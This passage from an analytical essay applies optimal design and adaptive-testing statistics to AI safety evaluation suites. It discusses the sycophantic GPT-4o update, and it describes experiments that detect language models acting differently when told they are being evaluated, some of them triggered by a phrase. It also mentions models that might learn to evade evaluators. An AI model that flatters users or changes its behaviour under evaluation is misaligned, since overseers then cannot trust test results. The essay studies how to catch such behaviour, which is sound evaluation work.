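Collins's doses had the best D-efficiency every time, even against a design meant to be D-optimal. Cui and colleagues attribute this mostly to the genetic change and the practical limits on their experiments. The genetic change cannot fully explain the result, because Collins's doses also did best under the parameter values from the summer, before that change. A likelier reason is that the robust D-optimal design had to assign 45% of its embryos to two fixed doses, zero and one high enough to kill them all. The researchers had also chosen its other doses to complement the summer results, which put it at a disadvantage when judged alone.

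The study is therefore not a fair trial of optimal design, but it shows that an expert's spread-out tests can be very efficient overall. They were much less efficient for estimating the RD50, where Collins would have needed up to 1.9 times as many embryos to match the best design. A safety evaluator who cares about one quantity would need a similar increase in probes if they spread them widely.

### Probes with predictable results

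For safety suites, the main danger lies in probes that the statistical model predicts a language model will pass. A probe's information includes the factor p(1−p), where p is the probability of a pass. This factor is 0.25 when a pass and a failure are equally likely, and about 0.001 when the language model fails once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who selects for information would therefore need about 250 of these rarely failed probes to replace one with even odds.

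That is reasonable for estimating θ, but it ignores how bad the failure would be. The evaluator could instead value each probe by the chance of a failure multiplied by its harm. A probe for a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts but does a thousand times as much harm would then be worth twice as much as the probe with even odds of failure.

D- and E-optimality are both poorly suited to finding rare failures, because both work from the same information matrix. E-optimality does help with a neglected dimension, since it moves probes to whatever the suite measures worst. If every available truthfulness probe had a pass rate of 99.9%, E-optimality would put more than 99% of the budget on truthfulness, while D-optimality would keep a 50/50 split. But 100 of those probes would still have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. If the pool also contained a truthfulness probe with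 a 50% pass rate and the same discrimination, both criteria would choose it and ignore the other truthfulness probes.

The value of p is also only a prediction. A probe predicted to pass 99.9% of the time might fail 10% of the time on a new kind of language model, and an evaluator who never runs such probes will not find out. Checking takes few probes. If the predictions are right, 20 of these probes have a 2% chance of producing any failure, so even one failure is good evidence that the statistical model is wrong. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 88%.

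Many evaluators make this check impossible by deleting the probes beforehand. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 probes, which either had no usable replies or gave every language model the same mark. Evaluators do this partly for a technical reason. When every language model passes a probe, the formula's fit keeps improving as the probe's difficulty falls, so the best estimate is minus infinity. But even 192 passes in a row are limited evidence that the next language model will pass. A probe that 1.5% of similar language models would fail has about a 5% chance of producing that result, and a new language model may not be similar. It would be better to leave such probes out of the fitting but keep them in a separate set, and run a random sample of them on each new release.

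Predictable probes can also help detect when a language model is being more cautious because it is being evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, in some runs only for one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for patterns of replies that were improbable under the statistical model, such as failing easy probes while passing hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary language models, this method caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which the language model was cautious throughout.

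The method needs some probes with predictable results. If an adaptive test used only probes with exactly even odds, every pattern of passes and failures would be equally likely, so none could look suspicious. Like Box and Draper's tests at the two ends, such a test is very precise if the model is right but of little use for checking whether the model is right.

Benchmark studies confirm that carefully chosen questions can predict scores poorly when the language models change. Bowyer and colleagues fitted their method to 30 language models from the weaker half of a public leaderboard and tested it on the strongest 30%, using a tenth of the questions from each of seven benchmarks. The method's typical error was 1.9 points on language models like those it was fitted to and 11.4 on the stronger ones. Averaging the scores on randomly chosen questions gave errors of 3.5 and 3.8. Some of the method's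 extra error must come from the regression that turns answers into a predicted score, but the error of an older method, which only takes a weighted average of representative questions, also rose, from 4.9 to 11.7.

Greater ability, rather than novelty alone, caused the problem, and companies expect their next release to be more capable. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of language models, such as all those from Meta, the chosen questions kept their lead, with an error of 1.9 points against 3.3 for random ones. These were capability benchmarks, and the errors concern average scores, so the results bear only indirectly on missed failures.

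Using random probes also sacrifices only a modest amount of accuracy when the statistical model is right. In the safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, ten adaptive probes predicted the full scores on three benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 probes, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing led for longer on a combined score for all eight, where random selection needed about 55 probes to match 25 adaptive ones. Ling and colleagues similarly report that their method of picking among random subsets remained competitive even with methods that could use data from hundreds or thousands of earlier language models.

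### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a company can run many tests and still lack the one it needs. OpenAI said its offline evaluations at the time covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Experts also talked with each new model, which OpenAI called "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users on the old version.

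None of these tests targeted sycophancy. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

The cause of the problem also made one of the tests less reliable. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test relied on the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. If people like being flattered, a language model trained to win their approval will do well on such a test even if it is sycophantic.

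OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Sycophancy was an unmodelled behaviour, so reallocating probes among the existing evaluations would not have measured it, whichever criterion OpenAI had used. It probably did not depend on a rare trigger, since the change affected the language model's general manner and some testers sensed it in ordinary conversation.

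Spreading prompts more widely would not have been enough either. Box and Draper's experimenter measures y at every test, so a test in the right place shows the error, but a safety probe records only what its scoring rule measures. If a language model flatters someone but gets the mathematics right, a program that checks the answer will record a pass. A person or another program has to read the replies without deciding beforehand what counts as a failure.

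The expert testers did roughly that, but OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision. Open-ended testing therefore needs a rule for what to do when testers have a vague worry but the metrics look fine. OpenAI said it would give such checks more weight, let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative, and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations, which should catch the same failure next time, but the other changes are more likely to catch a different one.

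One case cannot show how often this kind of testing is useful. Testers may also have had vague worries about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that delayed every update that worried its testers would release very little.

### Distance between prompts

A critic can fairly object that nobody knows how to spread probes evenly over everything a person might type. Space-filling designs work well with a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, but prompts can vary in many more ways. With three levels for each of 10 prompt features, such as length and politeness, there are 59,049 combinations. With 20 features there are about 3.5 billion.

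The objection is weaker for failures that change gradually. Box and Draper showed that an experimenter with many variables can minimise the bias from squared terms and pairwise interactions without filling the space, because the tests only need to match an even spread on certain averages. For 20 variables, 64 well-chosen combinations and some tests at the centre can be enough. So if a language model becomes steadily less safe as conversations get longer and users get more insistent, a modest set of varied prompts should reveal the trend.

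Jailbreaks often depend on a specific combination of settings. One may need a particular role-play in a particular language, and the model may refuse slightly different prompts. Few designs of reasonable size would include the right combination by chance, but software testers use covering arrays, which include every combination of any two or three settings.

Text also has no natural measure of distance. Questions about how to store two cleaning products and how to mix them may share nearly all their words, yet only the answer about mixing could help someone produce a toxic gas. A dangerous request in English shares no words with the same request in a cipher. Evaluators can use an embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together. OpenAI's LASER method samples conversations using embeddings, simple classifiers and reasoning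 models to find the ones most worth evaluating. But an embedding is itself a model fitted to past text, so a suite that spreads probes evenly across one still depends on a fitted model. It will cover the differences that the embedding represents and may miss others.

Random draws from real conversations require no measure of distance. They cover behaviour in proportion to how often people encounter it, so they suit problems like sycophancy. They are much less useful for finding attacks that nobody has tried yet, or that one user in a million tries, so an evaluator has to search for those deliberately.

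## Evidence from adaptive testing of people

Psychometricians have compared the D-, A- and E-criteria directly on simulated exams. They give each simulated test-taker a set of true abilities, let a computer choose the questions one at a time, and check how far the estimates are from the truth. These studies measure error in ability estimates, not missed failures. They are relevant to thin and empty directions, because a test that covers a direction poorly will estimate it badly. They don't include anything like an unmodelled behaviour, since the simulated answers come from the same statistical model that the computer uses to choose the questions.

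### A simulated exam with two abilities

Mulder and van der Linden (2009), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection*, generated a pool of 200 items that each depended on two abilities. Every test began with the same five items, and the computer then chose 30 more, re-estimating both abilities after each answer. The researchers simulated 100 tests under each item-selection rule for each of nine ability profiles, in which each ability was −1, 0 or 1. For comparison, they ran tests with 30 randomly chosen items.

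| Rule | Average squared error, first ability | Average squared error, second ability | Worst profile, first ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.911 | 0.868 | 1.128 |
| D-optimality | 0.432 | 0.454 | 0.509 |
| A-optimality | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.504 |
| E-optimality | 1.273 | 0.892 | 2.582 |

D- and A-optimality roughly halved the error of random selection, while E-optimality did worse than random. Even on the worst profile, E-optimality's error was five times that of the other two criteria.

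The largest errors under E-optimality were for test-takers who were low on one ability and high on the other. When the true abilities were −1 and 1, the average estimates were about 0 and 0.5, so the estimated gap was about 0.5 instead of 2. Under D-optimality it was about 1.7. A safety evaluator would particularly want to notice a language model with this kind of uneven profile, such as one that is very strict but untruthful.

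E-optimality also gave erratic results. When both abilities were −1, its error for the first ability was 0.092, the lowest of any rule, compared with 0.326 for A-optimality. But Mulder and van der Linden concluded that their findings "definitively" ruled it out for adaptive testing.

### An item with no value under E-optimality

Suppose the answers so far give an information matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), an example from the same paper. Its eigenvalues are 5, for the sum of the two abilities, and 1, for their difference, so the test measures the sum five times as precisely as the difference.

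Mulder and van der Linden include an item's discrimination in its loadings and consider two candidate items, with loadings (0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0). If the test-taker has an even chance of answering each correctly, the second adds 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16 to the top left entry of the matrix. The determinant becomes 3.16 × 3 − 2² = 5.48. The table adds a third candidate, (1, 1), which depends equally on both abilities.

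| Next item | Determinant (D) | Trace of the inverse (A) | Smallest eigenvalue (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 1.200 | 1.000 |
| (0.5, 1) | 5.44 | 1.161 | 1.029 |
| (0.8, 0) | 5.48 | 1.124 | 1.078 |
| (1, 1) | 5.50 | 1.182 | 1.000 |

The item (1, 1) is the best choice under D-optimality but scores zero under E-optimality. Mulder and van der Linden object that this contradicts the basic principle that every new answer should reduce the average variance. The item does reduce the average variance, from 0.60 to 0.59 per ability. But E-optimality depends only on the worst direction, which here is the difference between the abilities, and the item gives no information about that difference. The zero score is therefore correct if the only aim is to improve that direction, but it doesn't explain why the resulting tests were so bad.

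### D-optimality and the lagging ability

Mulder and van der Linden also point out that D-optimality already favours whichever ability the test has measured less precisely. With two abilities, an item with loadings (a₁, a₂) raises the determinant by

p(1−p) × (a₁²M₂₂ + a₂²M₁₁ − 2a₁a₂M₁₂)

The squared loading on the first ability is multiplied by M₂₂, the current information about the second, and the squared loading on the second is multiplied by M₁₁, the current information about the first. Suppose M is diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. If the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly, an item that loads only on the first ability, with a loading of 1, raises the determinant from 9 to 9.25. A matching item for the second ability raises it to 11.25, so the computer chooses that one. The paper calls this a built-in "minimax mechanism".

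In the simulations, the D-optimal tests measured the two abilities almost equally precisely, with average final variances of 0.50 and 0.51. This weakens the case for E-optimality, because an evaluator may get much of its protection from D-optimality.

However, a test can measure two abilities about equally well and still measure some combinations of them much less precisely. In those D-optimal tests, the variance averaged 0.93 in the worst direction, which was the difference between the abilities, and only 0.07 for their sum. An evaluator who looked only at the variance of each ability would miss this more than tenfold gap. A-optimality narrowed it slightly, to 0.85 and 0.10.

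The mechanism also depends on having good items for the ability that is measured less precisely so far. The simulated pool had items of similar quality for both abilities. But in the 100-probe example, truthfulness probes are weaker, and D-optimality leaves the truthfulness estimate with four times the variance of the strictness estimate. Mulder and van der Linden acknowledge that their conclusions apply to pools where all combinations of item properties can be chosen freely.

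### Choosing one item at a time

E-optimality aims to minimize the variance in the worst direction, but at the end of the E-optimal tests that variance averaged 3.67, compared with 0.93 for D-optimality and 0.85 for A-optimality. The search for items must have gone wrong, because if the criterion had merely been the wrong aim, the tests would have done well in the worst direction and poorly on average.

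One weakness of the search is that a single item cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue above the current second smallest. Suppose a safety suite has 4 units of information about strictness, 4.01 about truthfulness and none linking the two. A weak probe that adds 0.01 units about strictness raises the smallest eigenvalue to 4.01. A probe with loadings in the direction (0.87, 0.5) that adds 0.5 units raises it to only 4.007. A search that picks one probe at a time by E-optimality would therefore choose the weak probe, even though it provides a fiftieth of the information.

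If both values were exactly 4, the search would stall, as it does at the 20/80 split, and even an uninformative probe would score as well as any other. Mulder and van der Linden describe such a tie between three abilities and attribute the problem to items that load equally on all of them, but no single item, whatever its loadings, can raise the smallest eigenvalue in that case.

D- and A-optimality are much safer to use this way. In *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, Li and Zhao (2024) prove that when greedy rules of this kind use D- or A-optimality, the share of the test going to each type of item converges to the best long-run mix, even though the computer never plans ahead and estimates the abilities during the test. If the test neglects some direction, the inverse of the information matrix becomes very large there, and the rule soon selects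 items that measure it. Once the estimates are accurate, each further item moves the mix closer to the optimum.

In a simulation with three item types and two abilities, the greedy A-optimal rule was about as accurate as a rule that was given the true abilities and used the item types in their optimal proportions. It was more accurate than choosing item types at random.

The proof requires a smooth criterion, so it covers the criteria in Jack Kiefer's family that come close to E-optimality, but not E-optimality itself. With an exponent of p = −10, for instance, the best long-run split in the 100-probe example is 22/78, compared with 20/80 under E-optimality. The same criterion would also select the strong probe over the feeble one. An evaluator who wants worst-direction coverage from an adaptive test would probably do better with a criterion like this than with E-optimality.

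The theory assumes that the computer can use each type of item repeatedly, but in an exam every item is different and nobody sees the same one twice. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, from August 2026, proves that the estimates still converge to the true abilities in that setting, provided the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the length of the test and the average information approaches a limit. The eigenvalue condition gives even an evaluator who uses A-optimality a reason to watch the worst-measured direction. It remains an open problem whether the greedy rule is also optimal in that setting.

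### Doubts about the explanation

Near-ties between the eigenvalues are unlikely to explain the whole failure of E-optimality in the simulated exams. The items measured the sum of the two abilities much better than the difference, so the eigenvalues should seldom have been close. In the A-optimal tests, the worst direction accounted for 90% of the total variance. Minimising the total variance and minimising the largest variance should therefore have selected similar items, yet A-optimality did well and E-optimality failed.

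Errors in provisional ability estimates may partly explain E-optimality's poor performance. Mulder and van der Linden observed that for test-takers of extreme ability, E-optimality tended to select items of the opposite difficulty, which give little information. Inaccurate early estimates might lead to such choices. But the D- and A-optimal rules also used provisional estimates and did not perform poorly. Running E-optimality with the true abilities supplied, or with several items chosen at once, would have helped to separate the causes.

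Other research suggests that relying on a single provisional estimate can reduce accuracy. *Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wang and Chang, 2011) compared D-optimality with three other rules. One of these, mutual information, measures how much the next answer should reduce uncertainty across all plausible abilities. It improved overall accuracy and had the smallest error over most of the ability range.

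The finding that E-optimality fails still needs replication. The August 2026 study reran the nine ability profiles with 500 tests each but did not include E-optimality. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* lists D- and A-optimality and their Bayesian versions as the commonly used criteria, so E-optimality seems to have fallen out of use.

### Choosing the whole suite at once

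Safety evaluators often fix a suite in advance and run it on every language model, although researchers have also tried adaptive tests. When an evaluator chooses all the probes together, ties for the smallest eigenvalue stop being a problem. If the suite has 4 units of information about each of two traits, adding one probe for each, worth 0.5 units, raises the smallest eigenvalue to 4.5. Adding either probe alone leaves it at 4, so a search must consider pairs of probes to find this improvement.

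An E-optimal suite maximizes information in its worst direction, so if the evaluator knows θ and finds the exact optimum, no D- or A-optimal suite of the same size can have a better worst direction. The simulated exams are therefore a good reason not to use E-optimality to choose items one at a time, but only weak evidence against using it to plan a whole suite.

An evaluator who works in batches, in case the guess at θ is bad, can also avoid the problem by including at least as many probes in each batch as there are latent dimensions, so that the batch can break a tie between all of them. For a model with three dimensions, this would be a very light restriction.

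### Nuisance abilities and overall scores

Dₛ-optimality handles nuisance abilities, such as reading in a mathematics exam, by minimising the determinant of only the part of M⁻¹ that concerns the intended abilities. With one intended ability, this minimises the variance of its estimate. In the 2009 simulations, Dₛ-optimality produced 11% less error for the first ability and 16% more for the second than D-optimality did.

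The rule sometimes selects an item that measures only the nuisance ability. Suppose strictness is the intended trait, wordiness is a nuisance, and M has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1). The variance for strictness is 1. A probe that adds 0.25 units of information about strictness reduces this variance to 0.80, while one that adds the same amount about wordiness reduces it to 0.56. The wordiness probe reduces it more because it helps separate two traits that earlier probes mixed together. A safety team that removed every probe of a trait it considered harmless could therefore lose precision on the traits it cares about.

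*On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* also tests a softer version, which minimises the variance of the intended ability plus a small multiple of the variance of the nuisance ability. The table shows the average squared errors after 30 items chosen from a pool of 200.

| Rule | Intended ability | Nuisance ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.618 | 0.530 |
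| D-optimality | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| A-optimality | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| Weighted A-optimality, nuisance weight 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.199 |
| Dₛ-optimality | 0.144 | 0.249 |

With a weight of 0.1, the evaluator gets about 90% of Dₛ-optimality's improvement over A-optimality, with about half of its loss on the nuisance ability. This supports giving an apparently harmless direction a low weight instead of dropping it.

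An examiner who wants a single overall score can use c-optimality. When Mulder and van der Linden used it to target the average of the two abilities, the error in that average was 0.033, compared with 0.036 under D-optimality, but the errors for the separate abilities were 50% and 36% higher. This would be a poor tradeoff for a safety suite, because the overall score would be only slightly more accurate and it would be harder to see which trait was weak.

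### Pass marks and stopping rules

Some exams are used only to decide whether a test-taker is above a pass mark, much as a company has to decide whether a language model is safe enough to release. Van Groen, Eggen and Veldkamp (2016), in *Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing for Classifying Examinees With Within-Dimensionality*, propose choosing items that maximise the determinant of the information matrix at the pass mark, or at an estimate of the test-taker's ability projected onto the scale used for the decision. They use a sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop, comparing how probable the answers would be for someone slightly above the mark and someone slightly below it. In their simulations with multidimensional data, this method classified test-takers more accurately than a one-dimensional version.

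Suppose a company requires a strictness of 1 and uses probes with a discrimination of 2. At that pass mark, a probe of difficulty 1 gives 1 unit of information, while a probe of difficulty 3 gives only 0.07 units. The evaluator therefore concentrates on probes of difficulty 1, even if the language model appears to be much stricter than required.

To apply the stopping rule, the evaluator might compare strictness levels of 1.5 and 0.5. The chance of passing each probe is 73% at the higher level and 27% at the lower one, so each pass multiplies the odds favouring the higher level by 2.7 and each failure divides them by 2.7. If the company accepts a 5% risk of error either way, the test stops when the odds reach 19 to 1, which takes three more passes than failures. A language model with a strictness of 3 would be approved after three probes about 95% of the time.

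This method reaches a decision efficiently but is very poor at finding failures, because the language models that look safest get the shortest tests. A test with three prompts can reveal at most three failures. An evaluator could still use the method to decide when to stop measuring a trait, then use the rest of the budget for other kinds of probes.

In *Increasing test efficiency in between-item multidimensional computerized adaptive testing*, Paap and Braeken (2020) note that multidimensional tests typically select items to optimise overall precision, such as the determinant, but stop only when every dimension reaches a minimum precision. This mismatch is why the D split needs 60 more probes than the E split to bring both variances down to 0.05 in the 100-probe example. An evaluator could align the two rules by choosing probes for whichever dimension still falls short of its minimum.

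Reaching the target standard error once may not be enough to justify stopping a test. *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue* describes a questionnaire for people with rheumatoid arthritis that always asks 20 questions. Stopping when the standard error fell to 0.32 would have saved some patients 4 to 11 questions. But one patient's standard error met this target and then rose again after further answers. This can happen because the calculated information depends on the estimate of θ, so a new estimate can reduce the information attributed to earlier answers.

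### Content quotas

Test designers often set a test's content coverage themselves rather than leave it to a statistical criterion. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment* describes a suicide-risk questionnaire with 14 domains. The questionnaire uses D-optimality to select items, but it starts with the most informative item from each domain so that every domain is covered each time someone takes it. *Development of standard computerised adaptive test (CAT) settings* describes settings for the EORTC CAT Core for patients, which also require at least one item from every subdomain.

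Without quotas, an optimised test can use very few types of item. In one simulated 100-item test in the August 2026 study, the A-optimal rule used only five of the 30 available types. The other 25 were less useful for estimating the two abilities, but in a safety suite some of them might have elicited a failure that the statistical model did not predict.

A quota that reserved one place for each of 14 kinds of harm in a safety suite of 100 probes would raise standard errors by at most 8%, assuming that the rest of the suite kept the same mix. But a single probe would have only a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on one prompt in ten. The evaluator would need 22 probes in a category to have a 90% chance of seeing such a failure, so the quota should be larger where the harm would be severe.

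Quotas can also change which criterion works best. Mulder and van der Linden warn that their conclusions may not hold when an examiner restricts the choice of items and the items' content is correlated with their statistical properties. Safety probes could easily have this problem, for example if nearly all the probes about bioweapons were easy to pass.

### Optimal design in a Swedish admissions test

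The theoretical advantage of an optimal design can shrink considerably in practice. Bjermo, Fackle Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test*, studied how to try out new questions for a university admissions exam. Examiners have to estimate each new question's difficulty and discrimination, and they learn more by giving it to people of suitable ability. The study therefore measures error in the estimated properties of questions, not in the estimated abilities of test-takers.

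The researchers fitted a statistical model to real answers from 39,321 people to 80 questions. They treated the fitted values as the truth and simulated new exams 2,000 times. In each simulation, they compared D-optimal and random assignment of 40 questions to test-takers.

| What the researchers assumed | Gain in D-efficiency over random assignment |
|---|---|
| Calculation from theory | 15.5% |
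| Simulation with true abilities known | 15.5% |
| Abilities estimated from other questions | 10.3% |
| Question properties also estimated beforehand, from 200 answers | 4.8% |

In the most realistic case, random assignment would need about 5% more test-takers to match the optimal design. This is less than a third of the theoretical gain. The optimal design did worse than random assignment for 10 of the 40 questions, and seven of those were the easiest in their group of four. Bjermo and colleagues also cite a simulation study by Zheng and Chang in which random assignment often did about as well as the optimised methods.

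Safety evaluators usually have much less data than the Swedish examiners. In each simulation, about 9,800 people answered every new question. The largest item response study of safety probes used 192 language models, close to the 200 answers that gave only a rough first guess in the Swedish study. If an optimal suite is calculated from so little data, its real advantage will probably be smaller than calculated, whichever criterion is used.

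## Evidence on whether safety behaviour has a few stable dimensions

The 100-probe example assumes that an evaluator already knows the two dimensions that matter. In practice, evaluators have to infer them from earlier language models' results. An optimality criterion can ensure that a suite measures a direction well only if the direction exists, the evaluators have found it, and it still describes how the next language model behaves. If safety behaviour has two or three stable dimensions, an evaluator can cover all of them with few probes. If the dimensions change with every new set of language models, the worst-measured direction in the statistical model may be largely unrelated to the suite's worst gap.

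### How researchers count dimensions

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of latent dimensions that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. They compute the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the tests. If the tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1. A dimension that affects many tests produces a large eigenvalue, and dividing that eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the share of the variance the dimension explains.

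Large eigenvalues also arise by chance, especially when there are few language models. Researchers can check for this with parallel analysis. They fill many tables of the same size with random numbers and keep a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in 95% of the random tables.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 language models on 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and sabotage, using 904 scenarios. The largest eigenvalue was 22.28, or 60% of the variance, compared with a threshold of 5.34 from random tables of the same size. The second largest was about 2.9. They therefore kept a single dimension of general alignment, and suggested that a few well-chosen behaviours might serve as proxies for the rest.

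Self-preservation barely fits a single dimension of safety, under which the D-, A- and E-criteria would all agree. Its loading on the general dimension was just −0.11, and it was the only behaviour with a negative loading. A behaviour unrelated to all the others adds an eigenvalue of about 1, which parallel analysis treats as noise, however dangerous the behaviour is. An evaluator who designed a suite around the general dimension could therefore drop self-preservation. Petrova and Burden also warn that the structure may not be stable, since they had fewer language models than behaviours. The general dimension has a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index, so part of it probably doesn't measure safety.

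### Three dimensions in eight benchmarks

The largest study of safety probes, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, found more than one dimension. They fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each of their eight benchmarks, giving every language model eight scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 of the 192 language models that had a valid score on every probe they kept. One dimension explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

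They used the three-dimensional version but consider only "at least two" dimensions a robust conclusion. One form of parallel analysis kept three dimensions and another kept two. They also fitted multidimensional models directly to the individual probes and tested how well the fitted models predicted results for language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the predictions a great deal. A third helped less than half as much as the second, and a fourth about a sixth as much.

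| Dimension | Benchmarks | How the researchers scored replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

The group names describe their contents only loosely. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, falls under truthfulness. Each of the three groups also corresponds exactly to one type of scoring, so some of the apparent "contextual harm" may be a side effect of text matching. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model as judge would be an easy way to test this.

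Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, not the 0.8 that made strictness probes useful for predicting truthfulness in the V-optimality example.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a language model answers harmless requests that look harmful, correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same strong inverse relation among 53 language models.

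An evaluator who relies on the information matrix could easily misuse this finding. A probe with loadings k and a probe with loadings −k contribute the same matrix, because kkᵀ does not change when every sign flips. If harmful requests and harmless lookalikes both load on one strictness dimension, they are interchangeable under D-, A- and E-optimality. A suite could then consist almost entirely of harmless requests and still seem to measure strictness well.

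At a correlation of −0.7, though, each kind of score explains only about half the variance in the other. A language model might refuse innocent questions about killing a computer process and still help with a politely worded request for malware. An evaluator who ran only the innocent questions would think it strict. The pattern also does not hold for the language models developers most want to build, which refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

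The inverse relation also distorts overall scores. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three refusal benchmarks without reversing OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking of language models from 25 adaptive probes had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing it raised the correlation to 0.96. Across all eight benchmarks, the same correction raised the correlation for 25 random probes from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than they got from any method of choosing probes. An evaluator who uses V-optimality should therefore decide carefully what to predict before choosing probes.

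### Short tests and overestimated probes

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built adaptive tests, which beat random probes mainly when the tests were short, and a fixed test of 25 probes for each latent dimension. Compared with random probes, the fixed tests had 24% less error for strictness, 15% less for truthfulness and only 3% less for contextual harm, the dimension with the weakest support.

The gains are modest partly because the discriminations are themselves estimates. The researchers split the language models into two halves, picked the 25 probes with the highest discriminations in one half, and re-estimated those discriminations in the other. The probes kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

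Information depends on the square of the discrimination, so a probe that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides 46% of the information the evaluator expected. Without the prior, it would provide about 8%. This problem affects D-, A- and E-optimality, because an evaluator who searches thousands of probes for the most informative will pick many that looked informative only by chance.

### Checks for unusual patterns

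Psychologists use person-fit checks, which look for improbable patterns of replies, to find test-takers who cheat or answer carelessly. In the safety study, the check missed most of the language models that were cautious throughout, because a model that refuses everything a little more often looks like an ordinary strict model.

The check's detection rate also depended on what prompted the caution. It flagged only 18–20% of the uniformly cautious runs prompted by a plain instruction or a persona, but 70% of those prompted by an incentive. A second check, which compared each language model's strictness on 40 probes with its earlier score, caught most of the runs the first check missed. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of the altered runs of every kind.

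The comparison needs an earlier score for the same language model, which a new release does not have. A new version may also be stricter because its developer improved it. The researchers induced the caution with prompts, and a language model that learned to evade evaluators in training might be much harder to catch. The check is still useful for finding failures outside the statistical model, because an improbable pattern is a reason to read the replies. It cannot show whether the cause is deception, a faulty scoring rule or a new kind of failure.

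### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank language models in the same order. They ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and analysed 48 after removing those that barely distinguished between the models or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models similarly, even when their labels differed. Among benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative.

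A benchmark's scoring format often mattered more than the concept it tested. In a regression on both, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). The effect of concept disappeared when formats were reduced to two categories, benchmarks scored by a language model and all others. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests.

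One question in BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman going to the gym and asks which of them is strong, although the passage does not say. A biased language model might pick the man, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

These results held for language models released before and after October 2024, so they do not depend on one generation. Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations do not necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may cover several separate behaviours. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that one bias benchmark covers all of bias. Format effects are a particular nuisance for worst-direction coverage. If the statistical model contains a dimension for multiple choice versus free text, an E-optimal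 design may use much of the testing budget to measure that dimension precisely.

### Dimensions within one benchmark

Refusing harmful requests is probably the best candidate for a single safety trait, because developers train for it directly. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for such a trait in four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three were useless for this because language models passed 92–94% of their probes on average. That left HarmBench, with results for 81 language models on 398 probes.

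The researchers hid a fifth of the results and had each statistical model predict them. The table converts their error measure into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the true results.

| Statistical model | Average probability given to the true result |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter formula | 63% |
| One dimension, with an allowance for lucky passes | 72% |
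| Three dimensions, by type of request | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject | 77% |

The three types are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright requests differ from the other two because whether a language model can recite a song depends largely on what it memorised. Two dimensions still predicted better than one after the researchers removed the copyright probes, but only by about one percentage point. The data clearly reject a single dimension but do not show whether there are three or seven.

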